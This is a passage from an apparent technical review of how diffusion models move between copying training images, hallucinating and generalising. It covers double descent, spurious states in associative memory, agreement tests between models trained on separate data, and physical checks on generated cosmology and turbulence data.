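The quality curves differed from this prediction in two ways. The samples' distances to the training and test images differed little or not at all, even when the model switched from generating new images to copying training images. The distances also fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern Marion and Wu call double descent. Between the two falls, the model had a low training loss but its samples were far from the population distribution. The run they show in detail trained a model with about 92 million parameters on 2,048 images.

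*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) places the worst point of these curves at the start of memorisation. The second improvement therefore coincides with the spread of copying, which by itself would improve both distances. Copying may be enough to explain this improvement, but the temporary worsening before it still needs an explanation.

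Marion and Wu describe the cause as an open question, since splitting the losses by noise level did not reveal it. They did not see double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may depend on the dataset or the length of training.

Results from other studies are mixed. Marion and Wu see the same pattern in the FID curve that Bonnaire and colleagues published for 1,024 CelebA faces, although Bonnaire and colleagues describe FID as flat after its early minimum. In the run by Favero and colleagues on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, FID did not fall again after its late rise, but the model had barely begun to copy when training ended, so it may not have trained long enough for copying to lower FID.

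### Is this ordinary overfitting?

In supervised learning, double descent usually means that test error peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again for larger networks. Urfin and colleagues found a similar peak in the held-out loss of diffusion models, but only when each training image came with a fixed set of noise vectors. Marion and Wu used new noise at every step and saw no such peak in test loss, so their double descent is a different effect.

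Marion and Wu also argue that ordinary overfitting would make the training and test distances diverge, whereas both worsened together. But by their own triangle argument, the two distances must stay close whatever the cause, which undermines this reasoning.

The overfitting phase in Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' theory is a counterexample, because its samples shrink towards the average of the data and so move away from both training and test images. Nobody has shown that the UNets on CIFAR-10 behave this way, but the curves are consistent with it.

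Held-out loss and FID can also reach their best values at different points in training. Urfin and colleagues trained a small UNet on 2,048 faces with eight fixed noise vectors per face. The held-out loss reached a minimum and then rose, while FID, measured against held-out faces, kept improving until training ended. Fewer than 0.1% of the samples were copies, so copying does not explain the improvement.

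### How training settings affect the best quality before copying

Because quality can improve again through copying, the best score of a whole run may belong to a model that copies. Marion and Wu therefore compared the lowest sliced Wasserstein distance that each model reached before its losses separated at τ_mem. They varied one setting at a time:

| Setting increased | Range | Start of memorisation | Best fidelity before it |
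|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Later | Better |
| Parameters | 3 to 201 million | Earlier | Better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | Earlier | Worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Not earlier in proportion to the rate | Better |

Adding training images and adding parameters have opposite effects on memorisation, but both improve fidelity. Marion and Wu conclude that the ratio of model size to dataset size alone cannot explain generalisation. The path the network takes during training also matters.

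The effects of batch size and learning rate resemble a known result in supervised learning, where small batches and high learning rates lead to flatter minima of the loss. But here the benefit appeared before training reached a minimum, and neither setting had much effect once copying had begun.

The benefit of larger networks depends on when training stops. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each model at its lowest held-out loss, that loss fell steadily as the networks grew to about 240 million parameters. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that wide networks trained on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images copied heavily from their training data and generalised badly. The results are compatible if the wide networks were trained past their lowest held-out loss.

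A lower Wasserstein distance does not show which error a setting reduced. A larger network, for example, might lower the distance by producing fewer invalid images, a wider range of valid ones, or better proportions of each category.

### Is the temporary loss of quality hallucination?

The loss of quality counts as hallucination only if a larger share of samples falls outside the population distribution. A model could also score badly because it misses part of the population or generates valid images in the wrong proportions, as two models in the table of clusters do. None of the measures Marion and Wu recorded can distinguish these cases.

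Experiments on data with known rules suggest that some of the loss in quality could be hallucination. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained discrete diffusion models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar like the one Favero and colleagues used. Some of the grammar's rules were more common than others. The share of valid strings rose early in training, fell as the models began copying training strings, then recovered as they produced more copies, which are always valid. The fall came at the same stage of training as the worst sample quality on CIFAR-10.

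The proportions became wrong at about the same time. The models used the most common rules too often and the rarer ones not often enough, including in strings that were not copies. A single distance between distributions would not have distinguished this error from copying.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network stores training examples using neurons that had supported the rules. Validity dropped less in wider networks, which fits this explanation but does not test it directly. In their parity experiments, Wang and colleagues saw rule violations return slightly at the same stage, which they attributed to samples getting stuck on the way to a training image.

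Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 CelebA images and used a classifier to label attributes such as baldness in the generated faces. Both models generated too many faces with common combinations of attributes after FID had levelled off but before most of the copying occurred. During this phase, FID worsened for the model with 63 million parameters but not for the one with 109 million. FID may therefore worsen when combinations of attributes appear in the wrong proportions, but it does not always do so. The classifier did not check whether the faces were valid, so the study cannot rule out hallucinations.

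Pai and colleagues found a similar peak when they varied the number of training images instead of the training time. As the training set grew, FID improved while the models copied, worsened just after the set became too large to copy, and then improved again. The samples at the peak were new but blurred. They count as hallucinations under the density definition, although they contain no invented structure such as an extra finger.

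The two peaks could have the same cause. Since τ_mem grows with the size of the dataset, adding images to a run of fixed length has a similar effect to stopping training earlier. But the comparison is not exact, because more images also give the model more information. The CIFAR-10 peak may therefore reflect hallucination, but it is too early to conclude that it does.

### What a decisive record would contain

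To identify the cause, researchers would need to record more than a quality score at each checkpoint:

- **Validity.** The share of copies, valid new samples, malformed samples and clear samples that break a rule.
- **Proportions.** The share of valid samples in each category, compared with the population.
- **Variety.** How much the valid samples differ within each category, compared with held-out real images.
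- **Corrected scores.** The distance from the population after removing invalid samples, and again after giving the remaining categories their correct weights.

If the peak disappeared from the scores when the researchers removed invalid samples, hallucination would explain it. If it disappeared only after they corrected the weights, the cause would be wrong proportions. If it remained after both corrections, that would suggest missing variety.

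In the table of clusters, removing the samples at 0 reduces the fourth model's distance to zero, and reweighting the samples does the same for the second model. Neither correction helps the model that generates only +1.

Detecting a change in validity would not require many samples. With 2,000 samples, the number Marion and Wu used for the sliced Wasserstein distance, a hallucination rate of 10% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a rise to 15% would be easy to see. Small changes in FID need more care, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID often varied by up to 14% between consecutive snapshots of StyleGAN. Repeated runs would show whether a peak is real. Checkpoints would have to be close together around the start of copying, where a short phase is easy to miss.

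The main obstacle on CIFAR-10 is checking whether samples are valid, which would require human judges or indirect tests, such as agreement between separately trained models. The grammar experiments avoid this problem and already record validity, copies and proportions, but they do not measure how much each error contributes to a distance such as FID.

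## What do models generate when they are between copying and generalising?

A model starts to move from copying to generating valid new samples when its training set is slightly too large to copy in full. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) found that during this transition the model also repeatedly generates some images that are not in the training set. They explain these images using associative memory, the theory of networks that store patterns and restore damaged versions of them.

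### Stable states that match no stored pattern

The classic associative memory is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It has N units, each with the value −1 or +1. To store the patterns ξ¹, ξ², …, it sets the connection between two different units i and j to

W_ij = Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ

where μ numbers the patterns. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version x and updates one unit at a time:

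xᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ W_ij xⱼ)

No update can raise the energy, −½ Σ W_ij xᵢxⱼ, so the network eventually settles in a local minimum. If the damage is small and the network stores few patterns, that minimum is usually at or near the original pattern.

A spurious state is a minimum that matches no stored pattern. Three random patterns are enough to create one. Let x be the state in which every unit takes the value that most of the three patterns give it. This state agrees with each pattern on about three-quarters of the units, so Σⱼ ξⱼ^μ xⱼ is about N/2 for each pattern. The input to unit i is then about (N/2)(ξᵢ¹ + ξᵢ² + ξᵢ³), which has the same sign as the majority value, so no unit changes and the network stays in a blend of the three patterns.

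Interference grows with the number of stored patterns. The doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reviews the classical results. A network of N units can store about 0.14N random patterns, or 140 for 1,000 units. Well beyond that limit, it can't retrieve any of them. Newer networks called dense associative memories can store far more.

The energy of one dense associative memory has the same form as the log density of noisy training data in a diffusion model:

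E(x; σ) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²)

The training examples yᵢ act as the stored patterns, and generating a sample corresponds to recall. The gradient of E is 2(x − D_emp(x; σ)), so the exact denoiser leaves x unchanged at a minimum of E.

For the dataset with two training points, −1 and +1, this condition is x = tanh(x/σ²). If σ is at least 1, the only solution is x = 0, a minimum that matches neither training point. Pham and colleagues cite this kind of merged minimum as an example of a spurious state. When σ falls below 1, the minimum at 0 becomes a maximum, and two new minima appear and move towards the training points.

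The exact minimiser therefore has no spurious states left when sampling ends. Spurious samples can appear only if the network differs from this minimiser at low noise. In the earlier example with a capped slope, a cap below 1 would have this effect, because all samples would keep moving towards 0. Pham and colleagues accept that their theory describes an ideal network and that only experiments can show whether real networks have spurious states.

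### Searching for spurious states

Pham and colleagues trained models on 38 subsets of each of four image datasets. The subsets ranged from two images to the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Images available | Training images when spurious samples were most common |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | Slightly fewer than 21,379 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 7,724 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 5,862 |
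| LSUN-Church (churches) | 126,227 | 4,896 |

Each trained model generated four times as many images as its training set contained. The researchers then sorted every generated image by two distances:

1. If its nearest training image is within a threshold δ_m, the sample is memorised.
2. Otherwise, if its nearest neighbour among the other generated images is within a threshold δ_s, the sample is spurious.
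3. If neither condition holds, the sample is generalised.

The second rule assumes that many different noise inputs lead to the same image if it has a basin of attraction. A model that generates from a continuous range of images should almost never produce the same one twice.

Both distances tended to fall into two groups, and the researchers set the thresholds between the groups by eye for each training set. They used pixel distances for the greyscale datasets and LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images, for the colour ones. The thesis names FID instead of LPIPS, which must be a mistake because FID compares sets of images, not pairs.

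With few training images, nearly all samples were memorised. As the training set grew, memorised samples became rarer, spurious ones rose to a peak and then declined, and generalised ones became the most common. On CIFAR-10, spurious samples peaked at about 4% of all samples. The peak occurred with 5,862 training images for a network with 35.7 million parameters, and with 2,568 for a network with 8.9 million.

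This sequence comes from increasing the dataset size, not the training time. For each dataset, the main models all trained for the same number of steps, which ranged from 400,000 to 800,000 across datasets. Since copying starts later with more data, a single model might go through the sequence in reverse as it trains, from generalised to spurious to memorised samples. Pham and colleagues did not follow individual models through training, so their results do not test this.

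The measured share also depends on how many images the model generates. When the researchers doubled the number of samples, the peak on CIFAR-10 rose from 4% to about 6%. If a model reaches a particular spurious state with probability p, a sample in that state has at least one duplicate among M samples with a probability of about

1 − exp(−pM)

At the CIFAR-10 peak, M was 23,448. A state that the model reaches on average once in 23,448 samples would have a 63% chance of being detected, or 86% if M were doubled. The 4% figure therefore probably misses many samples from rarely visited states.

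### How large are the basins?

Pham and colleagues measured the basin around a generated image by adding noise to the image, denoising the result and checking whether the original came back. They made 20 attempts at each noise level and stopped when fewer than 80% succeeded. The strongest noise from which the model recovered the image gave the basin's radius R. They calculated the volume of a ball of radius R, which is proportional to R^d for an image with d pixel values.

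Memorised images had the largest basins and generalised images the smallest, with spurious images in between. As the training set grew, the basins of memorised images shrank towards the size of the spurious ones.

Comparing basins by volume exaggerates small differences in radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a basin with a 1% larger radius has about 19 trillion times the volume. The researchers also measured at most 512 images of each kind, starting with those closest to their nearest match, so the results describe the clearest copies and duplicates better than borderline cases.

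A second measurement was the curvature of the energy, which shows how strongly the score pushes back against a small change to an image. Curvature was generally highest around memorised images and lowest around generalised ones. On CIFAR-10, however, the curvature values for memorised, spurious and generalised images overlapped throughout the transition, so curvature alone could not identify a spurious image.

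The researchers also examined a few hand-picked images from Stable Diffusion. Some had intermediate curvature and resembled a training image except for details such as the pattern of a rug or the colour of the curtains. Different starting noise led to similar images, as expected from a spurious state. But the text prompt also restricts what the model generates, so this is weak evidence of spurious states in large models.

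### Errors or early signs of generalisation?

In a classical memory, every spurious state is an error, because the network is meant to return what it stored. Hopfield and colleagues proposed an "unlearning" procedure in 1983 to remove such states. In his thesis, Pham instead treats them as the first signs of generative ability, since a model in a spurious state produces something it was never given. Pham cites recent work on memory networks whose patterns share a common structure. When overloaded, these networks can form stable states near examples they have never stored. Pham does not claim to prove that spurious states cause generalisation.

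Whether a spurious image is a hallucination depends on the population distribution. Neither interpretation determines this, because a state counts as spurious based on how the model responds to nearby noisy inputs.

The parity images of Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between spurious states and hallucinations. Their pixels are black or white, so even a perfect model has a separate basin around every valid image. With groups of two pixels, there are 262,144 valid images. If 4,096 of them are in the training set, the other 258,048 are valid spurious states. A model that has not learned the parity rule also has basins around invalid images, and those images are hallucinations.

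The sorting rule would classify some samples as spurious even if the model were perfect. If a perfect model generated 16,384 parity images, four times the size of the training set, about 6% would match another generated image by chance but no training image. This is higher than the main peak on CIFAR-10.

| Generated sample | Has its own basin? | Category under the sorting rule | Status under the population distribution |
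|---|---|---|---|
| New parity image that obeys the rule | Yes | Spurious if the model repeats it | Valid new sample |
| Parity image that breaks the rule | Yes | Spurious if the model repeats it | Hallucination |
| New point on a circle, when the population fills the circle | No | Generalised | Valid new sample |
| Point in a gap between clusters, where the denoiser returns its input | No | Generalised | Hallucination |

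The label "generalised" therefore means only that a sample is neither a copy nor a repeat.

Pham and colleagues also trained models on points from a circle, where the population is known. With two training points, the model copied them. Spurious states first appeared with nine points, and with 1,000 the samples lay close to the circle all the way around. A spurious state on the circle would be valid, but one on the straight line between two training points would be invalid because it would lie inside the circle, where the population has no data. If the points were 40 degrees apart, the midpoint would be at 94% of the radius.

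A model trained on Fashion-MNIST repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve. Its training set contained many shirts with two sleeves or none, but not this shirt. Another example is an aeroplane with a large wing that was absent from the training data.

The shirt looks like a hallucination that combines parts of two kinds of garment, like the three-sleeved tops in Kamb and Ganguli, but one-sleeved clothes exist and a small training set could easily miss them. Training at the Fashion-MNIST peak left out more than 52,000 images, and searching those for one-sleeved shirts would give better evidence of whether the population includes them.

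### Why typical examples are copied first

If diffusion models behave like associative memories, they should memorise unusual examples first, because an isolated example has a distinct basin of attraction, whereas the basins of closely clustered examples can merge into spurious states. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested this prediction against two alternatives: that models first copy examples made of common features, and that rarity makes no difference.

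The researchers used an artificial grammar that builds strings of 16 symbols through four levels of rules. Every symbol has four possible expansions, and at one level they made some expansions more common than others, with probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% in one setting. All the training strings were different, so duplication could not explain why a model copied some of them first. For each training string, they recorded the first checkpoint at which it appeared among 100,000 samples.

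Strings made of common expansions appeared earlier. Chance explains little of this, because the grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings. In the setting above, even the most probable string has at most about a 0.3% chance of appearing among 100,000 samples from a perfect model. The pattern disappeared when only the first expansion, at the top of the grammar, had unequal probabilities. Datasets with more rare strings also took longer to memorise.

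Models copied parts of strings before whole ones. To measure this, the researchers looked at half-strings and corrected for matches expected by chance. If a share f of the valid half-strings for a rule is in the training set, and a share s of the generated ones matches the training set, the excess is

λ = (s − f)/(1 − f)

For example, f = 20% and s = 36% give λ = 0.2, as if the model copied a fifth of its half-strings and sampled the rest without bias. This excess rose before the first complete copies appeared, and it rose fastest for the most common rules. The excess does not prove literal copying, because a model that generates certain half-strings more often than others could have the same λ.

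### The "slop" phase

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues use "slop" to mean the overuse of common features, which they found before widespread copying. Most samples in this phase differ from each other, so Pham and colleagues' sorting rule would classify them as generalised.

A sloppy sample can be valid. Suppose a model uses the four expansions above with probabilities of 60%, 22%, 11% and 7%. The grammar allows all four, but small preferences compound over a whole string. Among strings that require eight such choices, 0.28% of those in the population use the most common expansion every time, compared with 1.7% of the model's, which is six times as often. The model also generates far too few strings with several rare expansions.

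This error is visible only across many strings. Each one is a valid new sample, but their distribution differs from the population's, so the model has lower fidelity without hallucinating more.

Both of their CelebA models went through this phase:

| Training epoch | 109 million parameters | 63 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Before generalisation | Before generalisation |
| 1,024 | Early generalisation | Early generalisation |
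| 10,000 | Slop phase, with early copying | Slop phase |
| 125,000 | Memorisation | Slop phase, with early copying |

The smaller model copied less but spent longer in the slop phase, so choosing a small network to avoid copying can make this bias last longer.

The researchers estimated how typical each face was from 38 attributes and the correlations between pairs of them. Typical training faces were copied earlier, as in the grammar experiments. The classifier that labelled the generated faces had an average accuracy of 91%. If it often missed rare attributes, the generated faces would seem more typical than they were. But the grammar experiments showed the same bias without a classifier, so classifier error is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

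In the grammar experiments, the held-out loss usually began to rise before the slop phase, when the model overused common expansions. Stopping training when the loss starts to rise would generally avoid the slop phase, but the two events can be too close together for widely spaced checkpoints to separate.

### Moving towards the training data without copying it

Models can also become biased towards their training examples without reproducing whole images or recognisable parts. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorisation, a systematic difference in a model's behaviour on training data and unseen data. One sign is the loss gap at intermediate noise, and they found another in the images a model predicts while generating a sample.

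Kaiser and Kollmann compared the denoiser's estimates during sampling with real images from the same class, using features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network. For each estimate, they found the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar validation images, then averaged the cosine similarities in each group. The relative affinity to the training data is

B = S_train − S_val

where S_train and S_val are the two averages over all estimates. They used 20 neighbours because they wanted to measure closeness to a region of the training data, not to one image.

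In a model trained on ImageNet, B was positive and largest at low noise. It increased with training time and model size, but similarity to the validation images did not fall. For example, if S_train rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and S_val from 0.59 to 0.67, B would triple from 0.01 to 0.03 even though the estimates had moved closer to both sets.

Kaiser and Kollmann also added noise to real images and had the model denoise them in one step. At low noise, these estimates were more similar to both the training and validation images than the estimates made during generation, even when the noisy input came from a validation image. They suggest that generation does not quite reach the region where real images lie, which assumes that DINOv2 similarity measures closeness to that region well. The difference narrowed with longer training and larger models, so samples became more like real images in general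 while their bias towards the training set grew.

A positive B does not show whether a sample is valid, since a six-fingered hand could resemble the training hands more than the validation hands. Kaiser and Kollmann do not establish how B relates to copying or leaking private data. The size of B may depend on the features, the sampler and the reference images. Their result resembles the drift that Garnier-Brun and colleagues found in finished images of faces.

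## How can the three outcomes be told apart when the true rule is unknown?

The three-curve test requires examples that researchers know to be invalid, so it does not help with photographs of faces, where no program can check every rule that a valid image must follow. Researchers can instead train a second model on different examples from the same population. If both models have learned the population distribution, they should turn the same starting noise into the same image. They should produce different images if they copy their training data.

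### The agreement test

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of UNets on separate subsets of CelebA, each containing 1 to 100,000 faces. Both networks in a pair then generated faces from the same starting noise. With 100 faces or fewer, each network reproduced faces from its own subset. With 1,000, the samples resembled training images but had distorted areas. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble their training images.

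The researchers first removed duplicates from the data. If the same photograph appeared in both subsets, both networks could copy it, and their matching outputs would be mistaken for generalisation.

Favero and colleagues measured the agreement between two models during training instead of comparing finished networks. They trained the models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and gave both the same starting noise and the same random noise during sampling. The models generated almost identical faces until τ_mem. After that, their outputs grew steadily less alike, and each model's samples moved closer to its own training set. Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that the models began to diverge when copies were still extremely rare, so falling agreement can be an early signal to stop training.

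The test is more informative in combination with a check for copies:

| | Sample is close to a training image | Sample is not close to any training image |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | Possibly a copy of an image in both subsets | Valid new sample or shared hallucination |
| **Models disagree** | Probably a copy | New sample that depends on the training set, valid or not |

A blend of particular training images would belong in the bottom right cell, because a different training set would produce a different blend. The top right cell is the main difficulty, since it contains both the best outcome and a type of failure.

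### Why two models can agree on a hallucination

Let D* be the exact denoiser for the population, and let D̄ be the average of the denoisers that a training method produces from different datasets. For a given noisy input, the expected squared error of one trained denoiser Dᵢ has two parts:

E‖Dᵢ − D*‖² = ‖D̄ − D*‖² + E‖Dᵢ − D̄‖²

The first part is the squared bias, an error that all the models share on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the denoiser depends on its training set. For two models trained on independent datasets,

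E‖D₁ − D₂‖² = 2E‖Dᵢ − D̄‖²

The exact denoiser D* does not appear in this equation, so agreement between models does not measure bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance, whatever the bias, and treat good visual quality as a sign, but not proof, of low bias.

On the parity images, two networks can agree on every pixel even though nearly all of the images they produce break the rule. This happens if both networks restore each pixel separately. A deterministic sampler then turns positive starting noise into a white pixel and negative noise into a black one, as in the example with two training points, so the noise alone determines the image.

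Two networks that had learned the rule perfectly would also agree on every image, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues' networks were close to the first case before τ_rule, when their loss was the same on training images and random black-and-white images. In Favero and colleagues' artificial grammar, two networks trained on separate strings produced similar outputs while both still broke the higher-level rules.

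Kadkhodaie and colleagues found bias in networks trained on 100,000 images of a disk that varied in position, size and brightness against a background of varying brightness. These images have only five degrees of freedom, so at low noise the best denoiser should keep five directions of variation and remove the rest. The trained networks also kept wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background, so their error was higher than necessary. Two networks of the same design would probably share this bias, so comparing them would not reveal it.

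Comparing different architectures seems to be a stricter test. For each of several image datasets, Hunt and colleagues trained a UNet and a DiT on each of two separate subsets, and built a local denoiser from each subset. Early in the networks' training, all six models for a dataset turned the same noise into very similar images.

However, local denoisers also produce errors, such as the three-legged trousers that Kamb and Ganguli report. Models with different architectures, trained on different data, can therefore agree because they all restore images locally, even when the result is invalid.

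### Model information

Pai and colleagues turned the idea behind the agreement test into a quantity called model information. It measures how much can be learned from a generated sample about which model produced it, and therefore about that model's training set. Formally, it is the mutual information I(Φ; X) between a randomly chosen trained model Φ and a sample X from that model.

Suppose there are four equally likely models. If no two of them ever generate the same image, you can tell from any sample which model produced it, and the model information is log 4, or 1.39 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If all four have the same output distribution, the model information is zero.

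Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate for images, but Pai and colleagues derive a formula that needs only the models' scores. In terms of denoisers, it becomes

I(Φ; X) = ∫ σ⁻³ E‖D_Φ(x; σ) − D̄(x; σ)‖² dσ

where x is a noisy version of a sample from Φ. The average D̄ now weights each model by the probability that x came from it. The formula adds up the disagreement between models over all noise levels.

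The ImageNet experiments covered four network sizes, from 6.7 to 83 million parameters, and 12 training set sizes of up to 100,000 images. For each combination, the researchers trained four models on independent datasets. Model information stayed near its maximum while the models copied training images, then fell around a critical training set size that was larger for larger networks. Copying stopped just above that size. With more data, model information declined in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training images, towards a small value that reflects estimation error and differences between training runs.

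The researchers used this pattern to predict the outcome of training the largest network on 250,000 images, using only results from the three smaller sizes. The measured model information was within 7% of the prediction, FID was within 15%, and the model produced no copies, as predicted.

Model information has the same limit as the agreement test. Let H be the hallucination set, and let P_Φ(H) be the share of a model's samples that fall in it. A general inequality in the paper implies that

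E|P_Φ(H) − P̄(H)| ≤ √(1 − exp(−I))

where P̄(H) is the average hallucination rate across models and I is the model information. If I is 0.01 nats, the right side is 0.10, so a model's hallucination rate differs from the average by at most 10 percentage points in expectation. But the average itself could be 0% or 90%. Low model information means that the models hallucinate at similar rates, not that those rates are low.

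The same inequality is more useful for copies, where it limits how much more often a model reproduces its own training data than the average model would. For photographs, the average model's rate is usually close to zero.

On ImageNet, FID improved as model information fell, but both depend on the amount of data, so the correlation does not show that low model information guarantees valid samples. FID also kept improving after the measured information had almost reached its minimum. To predict FID in that range, the researchers had to use the part of their fitted formula that continues to fall with N.

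The theory behind the formula also leaves out bias, because Pai and colleagues derive it from a simple case in which both the data and the learned model are Gaussian. With enough data, the model in that case matches the population, so variance is the only error that matters. If the same Gaussian model were fitted to parity images, different training sets would again produce nearly the same model, but almost none of its samples would even be black-and-white images.

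### An exact condition for memorisation

Local models start to memorise when a noisy patch is enough to identify its training image. Hunt and colleagues derive an exact condition for this in a broader family, Bayesian information restricted diffusion (BIRD) models, in which each pixel's estimate can depend on any restricted part of the noisy image, not only the surrounding patch.

Let C be the information available to a pixel, and let I(y; C) be the mutual information between C and a clean image y from the population. With N training images, the uncertainty that remains about which image produced C, measured as entropy, is

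S = ln N − I(y; C) if I(y; C) < ln N, and S = 0 otherwise

The model memorises when I(y; C) reaches ln N, where N is the number of training images. Below that threshold, several training images remain plausible and the model averages over them. For example, ln N is 10.8 nats for 50,000 training images. If a patch provides 8 nats, the remaining 2.8 nats correspond to about 17 equally plausible images.

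The result holds in the limit of large datasets and high-dimensional observations, under mild assumptions about the data. Measurements on Gaussian data matched it, and those on CIFAR-10 and CelebA were consistent with an upper bound calculated for real images.

Hunt and colleagues use "generalisation" for everything below the threshold, but stress that avoiding memorisation is not enough for good denoising. In one example at σ = 1, patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but a test image badly. Patches 5 pixels wide gave similar results on both images but restored neither well. The best width was 7 pixels, close to the threshold.

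This condition cannot identify hallucinations. A single black-or-white pixel provides at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, which is far too little to single out one image in a large dataset. A model that restores each pixel separately is therefore well below the memorisation threshold, but it does not account for the parity rule at all.

### Checking samples against known physics

Identifying a shared hallucination requires information from outside the models. Researchers in some sciences have this information because they know which statistics or physical laws a valid sample should follow.

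Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, trained UNets on between 64 and 32,768 maps of hydrogen gas from simulations of the universe. They first measured the share of generated maps that were new. A map counted as new if its similarity to the nearest training map was below a threshold, which they set so that 95% of training maps fell below it when compared with their own nearest neighbours. For UNet-128, the middle of three network sizes, the share of new maps rose from 0.338 with 512 training maps to 1 with 1,024. The larger UNet-256 reached only 0.836 with 1,024.

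All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with fewer maps used each one more often, which may explain part of the jump. Pan and Kern also warn that random noise would score highly on this measure.

They then compared generated and real maps by their distribution of pixel values and their power spectrum, which measures how strongly the gas density varies at each length scale. With 64 or 256 training maps, UNet-128 matched both statistics well, although its samples were almost exact copies of training maps. With 1,024 maps, the samples were new, but the power spectrum was wrong at some scales and the densest pixels were missing. The match improved again with 4,096 and 32,768 maps.

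Copies therefore fail only the novelty test, and the new maps from the model trained on 1,024 examples fail only the tests of physical statistics. Only the models trained on more data produce maps that pass both.

Pan and Kern also tested whether generated maps were reliable enough for cosmological measurements. They trained models to generate maps for a requested amount of matter, Ω_m, and used a separate network to estimate Ω_m from those maps. For each of 32 simulated universes outside the training data, they generated 64 maps and checked whether the range covered by the central 68% of the estimates included the requested value. Accurate ranges should include it in about 22 of the 32 cases.

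| Source of the maps | Type of output | Intervals that include the requested value |
|---|---|---|
| Real simulations | Reference | 27 of 32 |
| Model trained on 64 maps | Copies | 9 of 32 |
| Model trained on 1,024 maps | New maps with the wrong statistics | 15 of 32 |
| Model trained on 4,096 maps | New maps with better statistics | 25 of 32 |
| Model trained on 32,768 maps | New maps with better statistics | 24 of 32 |

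The copying model's estimates were almost exactly right on average. But its 64 maps for each universe were nearly identical, which made the intervals about 2.5 times too narrow and would leave a researcher far too confident in the result. When Pan and Kern used wider, 95% intervals, even those from the model trained on 32,768 maps contained the requested value less often than those from real maps. The study covers one set of simulations and one training set of each size, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

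A wrong power spectrum does not prove that individual maps are hallucinations, because the model could generate only possible maps but produce some kinds too often. This can happen when an imprecise score captures the overall shape of the region where the data lie but loses the finer details of how the data are distributed within it, as Shen, Hsieh and He describe in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*.

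### Stricter checks for turbulent flows

Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, recommend a series of increasingly demanding checks for generated fluid flows. They consider a correct energy spectrum necessary but not sufficient, because turbulence also contains rare, violent fluctuations that the spectrum does not describe. One measure of these is the flatness of velocity differences over a distance r:

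F(r) = E[(v(x + r) − v(x))⁴] / (E[(v(x + r) − v(x))²])²

For Gaussian fluctuations, F is 3 at every distance, but in three-dimensional turbulence it rises as the distance shrinks. A random Gaussian field with the correct energy spectrum would therefore pass the spectrum test but fail this one. Biferale and Buzzicotti suggest using such fields as a baseline to check whether a diffusion model does better.

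Researchers can also use physical laws to identify individual hallucinations. In an incompressible fluid, for example, as much fluid must flow into any region as out of it. A generated flow that clearly breaks this law is invalid, even if the average statistics are good. Some models enforce the law by design, so passing this check is not evidence of what else they have learned.

To detect copying, the review compares each sample's similarity to its nearest training example with the similarity between training examples. It recommends doing this at several length scales and for several physical quantities, because a model can produce new large-scale patterns while failing to generalise at small scales.

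In earlier work that the review describes, Biferale, Buzzicotti and colleagues trained a diffusion model on simulated paths of particles in a turbulent flow. The model generated more extreme fluctuations than any in its training set. Their frequency was consistent with the known statistics, which provided outside evidence to support them.

### Hallucinations that physical checks can miss

Statistics based on pairs of points cannot detect violations of a rule that connects more than two points. In the parity images with groups of three or more pixels, valid images and random black-and-white images have exactly the same average pixel-value distribution and power spectrum, so a model that ignored the rule would pass both of Pan and Kern's statistical tests. The same problem could arise in physics, where Wang and colleagues warn that diffusion models may fail to learn conservation laws that involve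 many connected quantities.

Averages can also hide rare errors. If 1% of the maps had 20% too much power at some scale and the rest were correct, the average power would be only 0.2% too high. Checking each sample avoids this problem, but only for laws that apply to individual samples.

A test based on parameter estimates detects only errors that affect those estimates. Pan and Kern tested only Ω_m, because their network estimated the other parameters less accurately, especially those that describe how stars and black holes affect the surrounding gas. A generated map could therefore show the wrong effects on the gas, and the network could still estimate Ω_m correctly from it.

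## Can hallucinations be detected or reduced without more copying?

Removing hallucinations raises the share of copies, valid new samples, or both, so a lower hallucination rate is an improvement only if most of the increase is in valid new samples.

Suppose a model produces 10% copies, 60% valid new samples and 30% hallucinations. A perfect filter that discards every hallucination leaves 14% copies and 86% valid new samples. The filter does not change the model, and copies already made up 14% of the samples that were not hallucinations. A correction that turned every hallucination into a copy would also reduce the hallucination rate to zero, but it would raise that share to 40%.

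### Detecting a hallucination from its sampling path

Aithal and colleagues noticed that the denoiser's estimate of the final image usually settles near the end of sampling, but keeps moving for samples that end up between clusters. They measure the movement by its variance over a chosen range of steps:

V = (1/m) Σ ‖D_t − D̄‖²

Here D_t is the estimate at step t, D̄ is the average estimate over the range, and m is the number of steps. The calculation needs no training data and no second model.

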